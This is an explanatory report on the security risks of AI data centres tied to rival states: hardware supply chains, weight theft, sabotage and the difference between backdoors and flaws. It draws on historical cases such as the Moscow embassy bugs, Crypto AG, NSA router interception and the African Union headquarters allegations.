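# Trusting AI data centres built, run or financed by a rival state

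## How another state can be involved in an AI data centre

An AI data centre is one or more buildings full of specialised computers that companies use to train and run AI models. The largest hold hundreds of thousands of processors, connected so that they work as one machine. No country makes everything that goes into one. The processors may come from Taiwan, the circuit boards from China, the electrical transformers from any manufacturer that has them in stock, and the money from a foreign bank or sovereign fund. Some of these suppliers and backers answer to a government that the user has reason to fear.

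A government counts as a rival state here if it has a motive to spy on or sabotage the user and can press firms under its jurisdiction to help. Which state is the rival therefore depends on the user. An American company that buys network parts from China has this problem, and so does a Chinese company that runs its models on processors designed in California. Most English-language analysis comes from American and British institutions and treats China as the rival, so it covers Chinese parts in American data centres far better than American parts in Chinese ones.

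The user wants assurance, which is evidence that justifies confidence that a product or building does what it should and nothing else. It is harder to show that a server has no hidden functions than to show that it runs, because an examiner has to rule out functions that nobody has described in advance.

### From the chip to the lender

The core of an AI data centre is its accelerators, processors built for the arithmetic that AI models need, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's Tensor Processing Units. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes how these chips hold a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, in fast memory in the same package as the processor. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Accelerators therefore handle the most valuable data in the building, along with whatever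 users send in. American firms design most of the leading accelerators, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and South Korean firms supply much of the memory. China has its own designs, notably Huawei's Ascend chips.

The accelerators sit in servers. Each server's main board has a management controller, a small computer that lets administrators control the server remotely, even when the server is switched off. The controller has its own network connection, runs independently of the server's operating system and can install new firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls a device's hardware. Guo and Tomlinson rank threats to firmware among the most serious that an AI data centre faces, because firmware runs beneath the operating system with high privileges, and a malicious change to it can survive a complete reinstallation. Contract manufacturers, many of them Taiwanese,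 assemble the servers in several countries. The bare circuit boards often come from China. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) names Victory Giant as a supplier to American technology companies.

Switches and cables connect the servers in a data centre. At each end of an optical cable is an optical transceiver, a plug-in module that turns electrical signals into light and back. All data sent over these cables passes through the transceivers, including updates to the model during training. A fault or hidden function in a transceiver could in principle expose or interrupt this traffic. Two Chinese firms, Innolight and Eoptolink, supply most of the high-speed transceivers in American data centres, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *China's Hidden Point of Leverage* (2026). No one has publicly shown that either firm's modules contain anything they should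 not. In an August 2026 *Network World* article about a possible American ban, the journalist Evan Schuman reported that analysts agreed the concern was valid but, for the moment, hypothetical.

Power and cooling equipment gives another state a different sort of access. A transformer does not handle data, but the computers stop without it. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University argue against treating all such equipment as equally dangerous, because the risk is concentrated in the digital controls that govern how power flows and is much lower in commodity hardware. This narrows the search for risky equipment, but the search is still difficult because, according to American Security Project, power distribution units, cooling controllers and building management systems come from a small group of makers with opaque supply chains.

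When equipment is scarce, developers become less selective and will seriously consider any supplier who can deliver sooner. *America's AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot*, by the Coalition for Prosperous America, which campaigns for American producers, puts US imports of data centre equipment at $653 billion in 2025. Nearly $580 billion of that was computing hardware and more than $70 billion was power equipment, for which the group finds growing reliance on China. It also reports waits of up to five years for large transformers.

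Contractors put up the building itself on site, wherever the equipment inside comes from. It has a data hall, where the servers are, and usually a meet-me room, where outside telecoms carriers' cables join the centre's own network. Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) tells owners in *Data Centre Security* (2022) to strictly limit access to meet-me rooms. The construction firm knows where every duct runs, and its workers have been inside the walls before the owner's guards start work. NPSA also advises owners to share sensitive design information only with people who need it, and to keep it off public planning websites.

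Another state can also be involved through the people who work at or visit a data centre. Technicians, system administrators, guards and visiting repair engineers all have some legitimate access, and some of them can reach the model weights. No US federal rule requires security clearances or background checks for staff at AI data centres as such, according to American Security Project, although commercial clouds that host federal systems must meet separate requirements.

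The owner and the lender are furthest from the machines. An owner chooses the operator, approves the suppliers and decides who may enter. A lender has whatever rights the loan contract grants, which may be very limited until the borrower misses a payment. British official guidance, as summarised by Data Center Dynamics, asks companies to consider how a data centre's location and ownership can affect access to sensitive information and strategic operating decisions. Location matters because local law may require companies to give the government access to data. NPSA gives China and Russia as examples of governments that may do this. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can also use legal process to make American providers hand over data they hold abroad.

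A "made in" label is a rough guide to origin at each of these layers. Many component suppliers outside China use Chinese components in their own products, as Schuman notes, so the label may name only the country where the last step of production took place.

### Built, operated, financed

A state's firms can build a data centre, run it or pay for it, and some of these roles give much more leverage than others. Headlines often use phrases such as "Chinese-backed" for all three.

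Builders and equipment makers can tamper with a data centre before they hand it over. Once their people leave, what remains is whatever they left in place and whatever they remember of the plans. The concern is that they may leave an implant, which is hardware or software secretly added to equipment to spy on it or interfere with it. An owner with time and skill can look for implants. Even equipment from an honest maker may contain one, because a state can intercept equipment on its way to the customer and alter it without the maker's knowledge, a practice called interdiction. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, distinguishes that kind of covert tampering from cases in which a government compels a supplier by law or reaches a secret agreement with it.

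An operator has access for as long as its contract lasts. Its staff hold the passwords, carry out repairs and install updates, so a disloyal employee does not need to hide a device, and misuse may look like routine work. Sweeping the building for devices on opening day does not stop an administrator from copying a file two years later. A manufacturer is also an operator to the extent that it keeps sending firmware updates to equipment it has sold.

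The problem is worse when a model's owner rents its computers, as many do. Guo and Tomlinson describe a "Trust Dilemma" with three parties. Users want their data kept private, the model's owner wants its weights kept safe, and the data centre's operator has to protect its machines from malicious code that either of the others might bring in. If any of the three has ties to a rival state, the other two have a reason to be suspicious.

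A state that finances a data centre may be able to gain access to it without having anyone on site. RAND describes how an adversary can build financial or legal leverage over an organisation through investments or grants that look innocent at first, and later use it to force the organisation to give access. An investor might, for instance, promote a partnership that gives a friendly institution legitimate access. The evidence of such leverage is in shareholder agreements, board seats and loan terms, so inspecting the hardware would not reveal it. Financing does not necessarily bring control, though, and a passive minority investor may have less practical access than the firm that services the air conditioning.

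These ties often occur together. A state bank may lend on condition that the borrower hires contractors from the bank's country. Those contractors may then bring in their usual equipment suppliers and stay on to do maintenance.

### Theft, sabotage and denial

Theft of a model's weights is the harm that gets the most attention. Developing a leading closed model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and the weights hold the result of that spending on computing, data and research. To use stolen weights, a thief needs little more than computers to run them and a description of the model's structure. RAND considers the structure harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might infer it from the weights anyway. The thief can also remove the model's safeguards and pass on an unrestricted version, according to *AI Security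 Priorities* (2026).

A thief needs to copy a model's weights only once, and the owner, who still has the original, may not notice. A company can change a stolen password, but no one can recall weights that are already on someone else's machines. By RAND's count, a leading model had leaked beyond recall at least once, and perhaps twice, by 2024. The damage shrinks as newer models overtake the stolen one.

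The size of a frontier model's weights helps the defender. They take up terabytes, so nobody can memorise them or read them out over the telephone, and moving them out of a building unnoticed is difficult. For this reason, *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* (Grunewald and Brass Gershovich, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy) calls weights "uniquely defensible assets". *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with research ideas, which exist in code, documents, conversations and people's heads, and can leak from any of them. Weights are files that a company can keep on a few guarded machines.

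Sabotage means making the system fail or, worse, making it produce wrong results without anyone noticing. It is hard to recognise because large data centres constantly break down on their own. Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware failures occur daily and sometimes hourly at the largest scale, and that defective chips that passed factory testing can return wrong answers without any error message. A breakdown is therefore weak evidence of an attack, and sabotage could easily pass for an ordinary fault.

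A state can openly deny a data centre what it needs by blocking exports, withholding spare parts, stopping software updates or ordering its engineers home. In 2025, the consultancy Gladstone AI predicted that waiting times for Chinese generators and transformers would lengthen "mysteriously" as China diverted them to its own facilities, according to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. Shortages can also have innocent causes. The United States has openly practised denial for years, using export controls to keep advanced accelerators out of China.

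A defence against one of these harms may do nothing against another. A stockpile of spare transformers protects against an embargo but not against theft. Even if an inspector could prove that every Chinese part in a building was free of tampering, the owner would still depend on China for new parts. IAPS treats Chinese components as both a tampering risk and a supply risk, and it helps to ask which of the two a proposed ban would reduce.

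### Backdoors and ordinary flaws

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, whether or not anyone intended it. A backdoor is a deliberately hidden means of access. The same few lines of code can fit either description, so an examiner who finds them may not be able to tell from the code alone whether someone put them there on purpose.

The computer scientists Thomas and Francillon tried to make the distinction exact in *Backdoors* (2018). They define a backdoor as an intentional construct that the system's implementer knows about but the user does not, and that compromises the security the user expects. It has four parts, all of which can be found by technical analysis: a source of input, a trigger that checks the input for some condition, a payload that runs when the condition holds, and a privileged state that lets the intruder do things that should be off limits.

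Thomas and Francillon model a device as a set of states with rules for moving between them. They distinguish several versions of that model, including the device as its developer conceived it, as it actually is, and as the user believes it to be. A backdoor appears in the developer's version and the actual one but not in the user's, while an accidental vulnerability is missing from both the developer's version and the user's. An analyst can work out how the device actually works by taking it apart, but has to infer what the developer intended, for example from the recorded history of changes to the source code or from differences between successive releases.

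A fixed password in a router's firmware may be a testing aid that an engineer forgot to remove, which is how manufacturers often explain such finds. It may also have arrived in another company's software without the manufacturer's knowledge, or someone may have put it there for a spy agency. Intent is hardest to prove when the flaw is a deliberate programming error, because a competent attacker will make it look like an accidental one. Thomas and Francillon find that many publicly known backdoors are so explicit that the manufacturer cannot plausibly deny them. But their examples are mostly simple, and a capable state has good reason to be less obvious.

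The American security firm Finite State analysed firmware from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei and reported that 55% of the images had at least one potential backdoor. When customers asked whether this was intentional, the firm replied in *Vulnerability or Backdoor?* that there was "no straightforward answer", and added in the title that it doesn't matter. The distinction matters little to an engineer, because the hole needs closing either way and a hostile state can exploit an honest mistake. It matters a great deal to a government deciding whether to exclude a supplier, which could demand better work from a careless firm but would have reason never to buy again from one that planted a backdoor.

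### The evidence an assessor can have

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether a data centre deserves trust:

- Records of origin trace who made each part and who handled it on the way, as far down the chain as suppliers know or will disclose.
- In a physical inspection, examiners open equipment, walls and ducts and compare what they find with the approved design.
- In a code review, specialists read a product's software for flaws and try to confirm that the product really runs the code they read.
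- Attestation is a signed report by a chip of what it is and what software it has started.
- Monitoring of traffic shows how much data leaves the building, when, and for what destination.
- Control of the building work means that the owner vets the contractors, guards the site and the materials, and restricts who sees the plans.

An owner can start monitoring traffic at any time, but control over construction has to be arranged before the building goes up. IAPS says that security features in general are simpler and cheaper to include at the outset than to add later, and that some cannot be added later at all. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that securing hardware supply chains and facilities would take years. Most owners who begin to worry about a rival state will therefore have to judge an existing building from incomplete evidence.

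Governments and companies have been in that position many times, over embassies, telephone exchanges, server boards and chips, and some of those disputes are well documented. For each of them, we should ask what each kind of evidence settled and how much still depended on whom people chose to believe.

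## Confirmed tampering: the Moscow embassy, Crypto AG and intercepted Cisco routers

Some cases of tampering with buildings and equipment have been confirmed. American investigators found Soviet listening devices in the structure of their own unfinished embassy in Moscow, and in typewriters that embassy staff were using. An internal CIA history recounts how the agency secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold deliberately weakened cipher machines to foreign governments. A leaked report by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, describes NSA staff altering network equipment on its way to customers abroad. The evidence in each case is either a device that experts examined or an account by the people responsible. This is a useful standard for judging later allegations, such as Bloomberg's about server boards made by Supermicro.

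### The embassy building

In 1969 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to exchange sites for new embassies in each other's capitals. Under the terms they signed in 1972, the host country's contractors would build the foundations and structure with their own materials, according to American Embassy Moscow's *About the Embassy*. The Americans would supervise Soviet workers on most of the rest, and only the interiors of the top four floors would be entirely American work.

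Washington accepted these terms even though Soviet agents had been eavesdropping on American diplomats for decades. *Introduction to 'Embassy Moscow'* (Hyde, 1990) lists the State Department's reasons: Soviet workers might cost less, Soviet firms had built every other foreign embassy in Moscow, and sending American workers there would have entitled the Soviets to send their own to Washington. Henry Hyde, the senior Republican on the House Intelligence Committee, also blamed the intelligence agencies, which were sure they could find and disable anything the Soviets planted.

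The Americans laid the cornerstone in September 1979. The next year Victor Sheymov, a defector from the Soviet intelligence service, the KGB, urged them to stop building. According to Hyde, he warned that the KGB planned to put devices into the concrete and steel so that nobody could remove them all. Work continued for five more years. American agencies obtained their first independent confirmation in 1982, but only tests in 1985 persuaded the government to act. On 17 August 1985, with the building 65% complete, the acting American project director told the Soviet contractor to stop, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cleaning the Bug House* (2012). Investigators found devices throughout the structure, along with wrenches, pipes and loose electronic parts that the builders had buried to confuse detectors.

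The United States then spent years deciding what to do with a building that nobody could show to be free of bugs. The Senate Intelligence Committee recommended demolition in 1987. James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary who examined the site for five months, wanted to replace only the top three of its eight storeys, although he reported that American experts did "not yet understand either the technology or the underlying strategy". In 1988 President Reagan said the whole building had to be demolished. The Los Angeles Times' *The Great Gaffe* put the possible total cost at $300 million to $500 million and noted that Congress had little interest in paying.

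In December 1991 the new head of the KGB, Vadim Bakatin, gave the American ambassador, Robert Strauss, the plans for bugging the American embassy building in Moscow and a case of the instruments used. Strauss told Bakatin that if he tried to use the building, people would believe the KGB had handed over three-quarters of the bugs and kept back a quarter. Even with such strong evidence, the Americans could check only that the devices on the plans existed, not that the plans were complete.

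The United States eventually rebuilt the part of the Moscow embassy it needed to trust. Under a 1992 agreement with Russia, American contractors demolished the building down to the sixth-floor slab and added four new floors and a penthouse. Sensitive work was done in the new upper section, and the old lower floors were used for public business. The embassy opened in May 2000 and cost more than $370 million, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

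### The typewriters

Embassy staff meanwhile went on working in the old building, where Soviet agents had been reading some of their typing since about 1976. *Learning from the Enemy*, an official NSA history (Maneki 2012), traces the NSA's discovery of this to August 1983, when the agency learned that a friendly government had found a Soviet device in equipment at its own embassy. NSA analysts examined the device and concluded that only the best-trained technicians would normally find it, even after taking the equipment apart.

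The agency therefore decided to remove all the equipment from the Moscow embassy and study it in the United States. Reagan approved the project, code-named GUNMAN, in February 1984. The ambassador told his staff they were getting an upgrade. About ten tons of new equipment replaced eleven tons of old equipment. Most of it was carried by hand because the Soviets had switched off the lift for "preventive maintenance".

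The swap was difficult for reasons that anyone auditing a data centre would recognise. The embassy had no central inventory, and diagrams often did not match the machines suppliers had delivered. The NSA needed 250 typewriters and could get only 50, so it replaced the ones in the most sensitive areas. It also had to keep the Soviets from tampering with the new equipment in transit. Before shipping, its staff X-rayed and dismantled each item so they had a record to compare it with later, and sealed it in packaging they believed the Soviets could not copy.

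About 25 people then examined the old equipment, comparing X-rays of each item with X-rays of known good examples. On the evening of 23 July 1984 a technician working alone noticed an extra coil in a typewriter's power switch and X-rayed the whole machine. The next morning his colleagues argued about whether he had found a bug or a model with added memory, since some typewriters legitimately had extra circuits. It turned out to be a bug, and six of the 44 typewriters in the shipment had one. Searches found seven more in Moscow and three at the consulate in Leningrad, making sixteen in all.

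Maneki gives no total cost for the inspection. The team worked six days a week and had used some 10,000 sheets of film by the time the technician made the discovery. The team gave him a $5,000 bonus. He said he had been lucky and could easily have missed it.

A technician who examined typewriters at the embassy in 1978 missed the bugs. The technician assumed that any alteration would involve the power supply and X-rayed only those parts, but the bugs then in use ran on batteries. Inspectors also found an antenna in the embassy chimney that year but never worked out what it was for. Much of the inspection teams' equipment dated from the 1950s, and the Soviets could turn the bugs off remotely while a team was in the building.

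After the discovery, nobody could measure the damage. The FBI tried to establish who had used the sixteen machines, but the State Department destroyed such records every two years. Investigators thought Soviet intelligence had most likely altered the typewriters while Soviet customs held them, which would make this a case of interdiction. They found no sign that any American had helped.

### Crypto AG

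Customers of Crypto AG, which sold encryption equipment to more than 120 countries, had a harder problem because the people who altered the machines owned the company. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020), a Washington Post investigation, reconstructs the company's history from internal CIA and German intelligence accounts that the newspaper obtained with the German broadcaster ZDF. In 1951 the founder, Boris Hagelin, agreed to sell his best machines only to countries that the United States approved. By 1967 the NSA was designing the inner workings of a new model. In 1970 the CIA and the West German intelligence service, the BND, bought the company for about $5.75 million, and a Liechtenstein law firm hid their names.

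The BND agreed to sell its half of Crypto AG to the CIA in 1993. The CIA became sole owner on 30 June 1994, according to Crypto Museum, an online museum of cipher machines. It sold off the company's assets in 2018, ending 48 years of secret ownership. Throughout that period, the company made secure machines for friendly governments and weakened ones for everyone else. At times, messages from the weakened machines made up roughly 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded.

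People suspected Crypto AG almost from the start, and the Soviet Union and China never bought from it. Its own engineers kept finding weaknesses that managers would not let them fix. The chief executive fired one engineer in 1977 after the NSA suddenly could no longer read Syrian messages.

In the same year, the company's former head of research and development correctly told the Swiss federal police that German and American intelligence owned the firm and made it weaken the machines it exported. *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services, describes the investigation that followed. The army's signals office advised the police to obtain a suspect machine from abroad and test it. Getting one from a neighbouring country took until 1982. A year later, the office reported that it could neither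 prove nor conclusively refute the allegation. It had found a discrepancy between the machine's circuits and its user documentation, which was suspicious but could have had an innocent explanation.

The testers had a specific accusation from a well-placed insider and a machine to take apart, but they still could not confirm it. Crypto AG's owners wanted that kind of result. By the BND's account, as Miller reports it, the weaknesses had to be "undetectable by usual statistical tests" and easy to pass off as mistakes if anyone found them. Company policy was therefore to build in deliberate flaws that looked accidental, which is Thomas and Francillon's hardest case.

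After the Falklands War of 1982, Argentina was convinced that its Crypto AG equipment had let Britain read its messages. The company sent its scientific adviser, Kjell-Ove Widman, a respected mathematician who was secretly working for the CIA and BND. He blamed an outdated speech scrambler and assured the Argentines that nobody could break their main machine, and they kept buying from the company.

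Iran had suspicions of its own, which grew in 1986 when Reagan publicly described messages between Libya, which also used Crypto machines, and its embassy in East Berlin. In 1992 Iran arrested a Crypto salesman, Hans Bühler, who knew nothing about the company's ownership or the machines' weaknesses, and held him for nine months. After he came home and talked to the press, at least six countries cancelled or suspended their contracts. Iran resumed its purchases almost immediately.

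Bühler's story also prompted a second Swiss police inquiry, in 1994. Officers interviewed him and twenty other people connected with the company, only two of whom could report manipulation. They traced the ownership as far as a Liechtenstein foundation with German capital, but ended the inquiry in 1995 without learning who was behind it. Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known since the autumn of 1993, but told the police it had no indication that foreign intelligence services were behind the company. Meanwhile, it was gathering technical details so that it could read the weakened machines' traffic itself. The Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation found that no defence minister before the one in office in 2019 had heard of this.

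Suspicions about Crypto AG became certainty only when someone gave the CIA and BND histories to journalists. American and German officials did not dispute that the histories were authentic. The Swiss committee got its own copy of the CIA history and had no doubt that it was authentic, despite finding errors in the passages on Switzerland.

The Swedish entrepreneur Andreas Linde bought the company's international business in 2018. He told Miller that he had dismissed the old allegations as "just rumors". Foreign governments were still buying the machines, and he assumed that these customers had tested them thoroughly and would have stopped buying if they had found anything. Any of those governments could have assumed the same about the others. A long list of important customers is therefore weak evidence that a product is safe, unless at least one of them has examined it independently and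 is free to say what it found.

### Routers on their way to customers

In May 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published a June 2010 report by the head of an NSA department, which the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden had leaked. *How the NSA tampers with US-made internet routers* (Greenwald, 2014) describes how the agency routinely received or intercepted routers, servers and other network devices leaving the United States, installed surveillance tools in them, repackaged them with a factory seal and sent them on. Photographs showed NSA employees opening a box with a Cisco logo. In January 2015 Der Spiegel published a fuller version of the report. A passage quoted in *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception* (Schneier, 2015) describes an implant that first contacted the agency several months after NSA staff had installed it.

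Greenwald and Der Spiegel published the agency's own description of its work. This is strong evidence that the NSA intercepted the routers, but it gives customers no signs of tampering to look for. Cisco's *Customer Recommendations*, issued within days of Greenwald's book, pointed out that the allegations identified no specific products, techniques or new vulnerabilities, so the company could offer only general advice on securing and monitoring a network. Cisco also said that it did not work with any government to weaken its products. A spokesman said in TechRadar's *If the US government tapped Cisco routers* that if the interception happened, it was without Cisco's knowledge or permission.

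Greenwald's account fits that denial, since interdiction does not need the maker's help. Cisco's chief executive, John Chambers, wrote to President Obama on 15 May to ask for "rules of the road", saying "We simply cannot operate this way." *Cisco CEO asks Obama to curb NSA surveillance* (Scuiletti, 2014) reproduces the letter. Silicon UK's *Cisco's Chambers Writes To Obama Over NSA Spying* reports that Cisco told investors customers in some developing economies had delayed purchases because of the scandal. By March 2015 Cisco was shipping some equipment to fake addresses, which makes it harder for an interceptor to tell which parcel is going to an interesting customer. The customer still has to trust Cisco and everyone who handles the parcel later.

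Greenwald pointed out that the American government had spent years warning other countries about Chinese routers on the same grounds. China has since used American precedents against Nvidia.

### What exposed the tampering

Routine inspection uncovered none of these four operations. An ally's warning led to the discovery of the tampering in the typewriters, a defector's warning led to the discovery of the tampering in the embassy building, and leaks exposed Crypto AG and the interception of routers. Laboratory work was decisive for the typewriters, but only after the NSA had received the warning and moved the equipment somewhere it could be examined properly.

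The record is biased, though, because a government that finds a bug during a routine sweep may not disclose it, and undiscovered devices can't be counted. Some inspections did succeed. In 1952 the standard detectors found nothing at the American ambassador's residence in Moscow, but technicians suspected that their methods were out of date. They searched again and found a microphone inside a carved seal that Soviet schoolchildren had given to an earlier ambassador. When the United States displayed the seal at the United Nations in 1960, it said it had recovered more than 100 similar devices from its missions and residences in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe.

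Swiss authorities could test Crypto AG's cipher machines and even influence their design. The Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation considers this access important and believes that the company never sold those authorities weakened machines. It says such access is possible only with suppliers who develop and build their products in Switzerland, and concludes that the government should not buy encryption from foreign suppliers at all. The Swiss case is limited evidence that inspection works, because Crypto AG's owners meant Switzerland to have the secure versions anyway. Very few countries could avoid foreign suppliers when buying AI chips.

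### Controlling the construction site

The Soviets were building their own new embassy in Washington under the same 1972 agreement, and ran the site quite differently. They found bugs in a toilet partition that suppliers had delivered, according to Kessler (1987), in *The Secrets of Mount Alto*, and from then on insisted on inspecting every piece of material as it arrived. They X-rayed all the structural steel, which cost them an extra $50,000. The Senate Intelligence Committee compared the two sites in 1987, and Air & Space Forces Magazine summarises its findings:

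| | Soviet embassy in Washington | American embassy in Moscow |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete | Poured on site only | Cast elsewhere, with no American supervision |
| Supervision | About 30 Soviet personnel for about 100 workers | 20 to 30 Americans for 800 or more workers |
| Materials | Careful inspection; work could stop for questions | Less strict inspection; the schedule came first |
| Building plans | Vague labels such as "office space" | Offices identified by name |
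| Site security | Badges, a guarded perimeter and many cameras | Sensors and cameras, which "mishaps" soon disabled |

A bug is much easier to find in a toilet partition on a delivery lorry than in a finished concrete column. Inspection on arrival also lets the owner reject a suspect part without having to prove that it is bugged. By the time American specialists began searching seriously in Moscow, they faced what the Senate committee called "a huge prefabricated structure already in place".

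The United States tightened its practice afterwards. Before diplomats could move into the rebuilt Moscow embassy, the State Department needed a certificate that the work met the construction-security requirements of a 1987 law, Public Law 100-204. The architects and builders held top-secret clearances, and workers signed secrecy oaths. Armed American guards escorted building materials, furniture and equipment into Russia from Finland. Maneki reports that the State Department also opened a facility in 1988 to inspect and package machines that handle unencrypted text before sending them to its embassies.

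Intelligence Community Directive 705 and its technical specifications now set the main American rules for rooms that hold the most sensitive intelligence. Each project needs a construction security plan, which sets out who may work on the site, how materials reach it and who controls the entrance. A site security manager enforces the plan. If uncleared workers take part in a project abroad, the plan can require cleared guards and specially trained observers to watch them. The official who accredits the finished room relies on the record of how it was built as well as on a final inspection.

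Such rules shift trust from the building to the people who guard it, so a disloyal guard or a corrupt supervisor can defeat them. They also cover only what goes in during construction, but the bugged typewriters arrived at a building that had been in use for more than twenty years, and an AI data centre receives new servers throughout its life. The directive does not cover a commercial data centre unless it contains rooms for such intelligence, so an owner who wants similar control has to write it into the building contract.

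## The African Union headquarters

The Chinese government paid for the main building of the African Union (AU) headquarters in Addis Ababa, Ethiopia, and a Chinese state-owned company built it. In January 2018 the French newspaper Le Monde reported that computers there had sent confidential data to servers in Shanghai every night for five years. China and the AU's leaders denied the report, and nobody has published technical evidence that would settle the matter. The case is much less certain than that of the bugged embassy in Moscow, but it is closer to the problem of an AI data centre because Chinese organisations supplied the money, the building, most of the computer systems and some of the maintenance.

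### The building and its computers

China announced the headquarters project in 2006 and handed over the finished complex in January 2012. It cost $200 million and included a 20-storey office tower, a 2,500-seat conference hall and the furniture, according to *The African Union headquarters hack and Australia's 5G network* (2018), an article in The Strategist by Danielle Cave of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. Cave pointed out that the press had overlooked Huawei's role in supplying most of the computer systems. The AU signed a contract with Huawei on 4 January 2012, 25 days before the building hosted its first summit.

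Huawei installed what it called a desktop cloud. Staff worked at simple terminals, while their programs and files stayed on central servers in the AU's data centre. Huawei advertised this as a protection against data theft, since the terminals stored no data. The design also puts an organisation's work in one place, so anyone who controls the central servers can read much of it.

A second Chinese grant, of 237 million yuan, paid for more equipment and systems in the complex, which the AU took over in January 2016, according to AidData's *Chinese Government provides RMB 237 million grant for African Union Conference Center*. That April the AU opened a new data centre to host its websites, servers and data. Its press release, *Deputy Chairperson Erastus Mwencha Presides at the Launching* (2016), does not name the supplier. The reported theft began before these changes and continued after them,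 so it is not clear whether the servers involved were old, new or both.

### What Le Monde reported

New America's *What's the Deal with Huawei and This African Union Headquarters Hack?* (2019) summarises the article. In January 2017 a computer scientist at the AU noticed that its servers were sending large amounts of data between midnight and 2 a.m., when, as the South African newspaper Mail & Guardian noted, the building was almost empty. The data was going to servers in Shanghai, reportedly every night since January 2012. Security experts then searched the building and removed microphones from desks and walls.

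The AU said nothing publicly for a year. On 26 January 2018, just before an AU summit, Le Monde published an account from several unnamed people inside the organisation. Three days later the Financial Times reported that it had confirmed the theft, also without naming its sources, while AU spokespeople declined to comment. The second report is stronger evidence that people inside the AU believed the story than that the story was true, because the newspapers may have spoken to the same people, or to people who had heard it from them.

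### The denials

China's ambassador to the AU, Kuang Weilin, called the report "preposterous and absurd", according to Hong Kong Free Press (2018), and questioned Le Monde's motives in publishing it. The foreign ministry in Beijing called it "utterly groundless and ridiculous", according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (Bhaya, *China, African leaders slam French report on AU headquarters hacking as 'ridiculous'*). China would presumably have denied the report whether or not it was true.

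The AU's denial deserves more weight, because the AU was the supposed victim. Moussa Faki Mahamat, then chair of its Commission, said at the end of the summit that he had seen "no evidence of espionage in the building". On 8 February, beside the Chinese foreign minister in Beijing, he called the claims "totally false allegations". According to Reuters, he said the AU does not handle secret defence files, so he could not see why China would donate a building to spy on the AU.

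That argument is weak, because the AU has plenty that would interest a foreign government. Huawei's marketing text, which Cave quotes, described most of the information at AU conferences as confidential. The AU also organises peace operations, and its Commission put $336 million of a $753 million budget into its Peace Fund in 2017, according to the World Bank's *Support for Capacity Development of the African Union Commission* (2018).

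Faki also had reasons to avoid a quarrel. On the same visit he announced that the AU would open an office in Beijing with Chinese government support, as Macau Daily Times reported. His denial may still have been true, since someone who had looked into the story and found nothing would have said the same, but he didn't describe any investigation. Another AU commissioner, Victor Harison, later rejected the story too, saying only that he respected the chairperson's response, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *AU refutes report of China spying on its headquarters*. Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, who had just become chair of the AU itself, said he would not have worried about spying in the building and wished Africans had built it themselves.

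Huawei's denial is the most specific. In a statement on its work for the AU, Huawei wrote that the AU's own staff ran the systems, that Huawei had no access to AU data, and that the equipment did not store or process "core business data". The last claim is hard to reconcile with the marketing text, in which Huawei said it had "deployed all computing and storage resources" in the AU's central data centre. Both could be true if the AU kept its most important records on other machines, but Huawei did not say where those records were.

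Lane (2018), a Huawei public affairs director, also made a commercial argument in *African Union accuses China of hacking its HQ*, a reply to an email discussion in Kenya. He wrote that two-thirds of Huawei's sales were outside China and would suffer if it ever helped spies, and that customers inspect its equipment closely. Huawei did have a lot to lose, but so did Crypto AG, which secretly helped US and West German intelligence for decades.

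### Observation and inference

AU staff could have observed some of what Le Monde reported directly. The rest is a conclusion that they or the newspaper drew.

| Reported claim | Basis | Evidence missing from the public record |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic peaked every night between midnight and 2 a.m. | Observation by unnamed AU staff | Traffic records and the amount of data |
| The data went to Shanghai | Observation by unnamed AU staff | The servers' addresses and who controlled them |
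| It began in January 2012 | Unclear | Records going back five years |
| Desks and walls contained microphones | Observation during a search | Photographs, or any sign of who made or planted them |
| The computer systems contained backdoors | Inference | A technical analysis of the machines |
| The Chinese government was responsible | Inference from the destination and the building's origin | Anything that links a Chinese agency to the transfers |

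No AU employee has confirmed the story under their own name, and no forensic report is public. *African Union headquarters hack (2018)*, De Tomas Colatin's case summary for lawyers, does not identify the affected network and lists the purpose of the theft as unknown.

The burst of traffic at midnight was alarming because it went to an address in Shanghai. The hour alone was not suspicious, because administrators often schedule backups for the night. But the address shows only where the data went first. The server there could have been used by a Chinese agency, by a criminal renting space on it, or by someone who had broken into it to hide their own location.

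The start date of January 2012 is not well supported. Staff who discovered the transfers in 2017 could have traced them back that far only if someone had kept traffic records for the whole period. Without those records, they may have assumed that the transfers began when the building opened.

The published accounts do not connect the microphones to the servers, and China was not the only state with an interest in the AU. Le Monde also reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that Britain's GCHQ had intercepted AU communications in 2009 and 2010.

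New America found that Le Monde had offered no evidence of backdoors beyond the claim itself, which probably came from the AU's computer scientist. Others then repeated the claim as fact. The Mail & Guardian wrote that China had inserted a backdoor into the network. Privacy International's *China spies on African Union Addis Ababa headquarter* describes an undocumented portal that gave Chinese administrators access to the whole system.

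### Three ways it could have happened

If the transfers took place, Huawei may have helped. Cave did not claim that it had, but she found it hard to see how the main supplier could have overlooked a nightly theft for about five years. Her argument depends on whether Huawei also ran the network, since a company that only installs the equipment may never see such traffic. Huawei says that AU staff ran it, and by Le Monde's account they missed the transfers for just as long. Cave also cited a Chinese law that obliges companies to assist intelligence work, but China adopted that law in June 2017, after the transfers had reportedly stopped.

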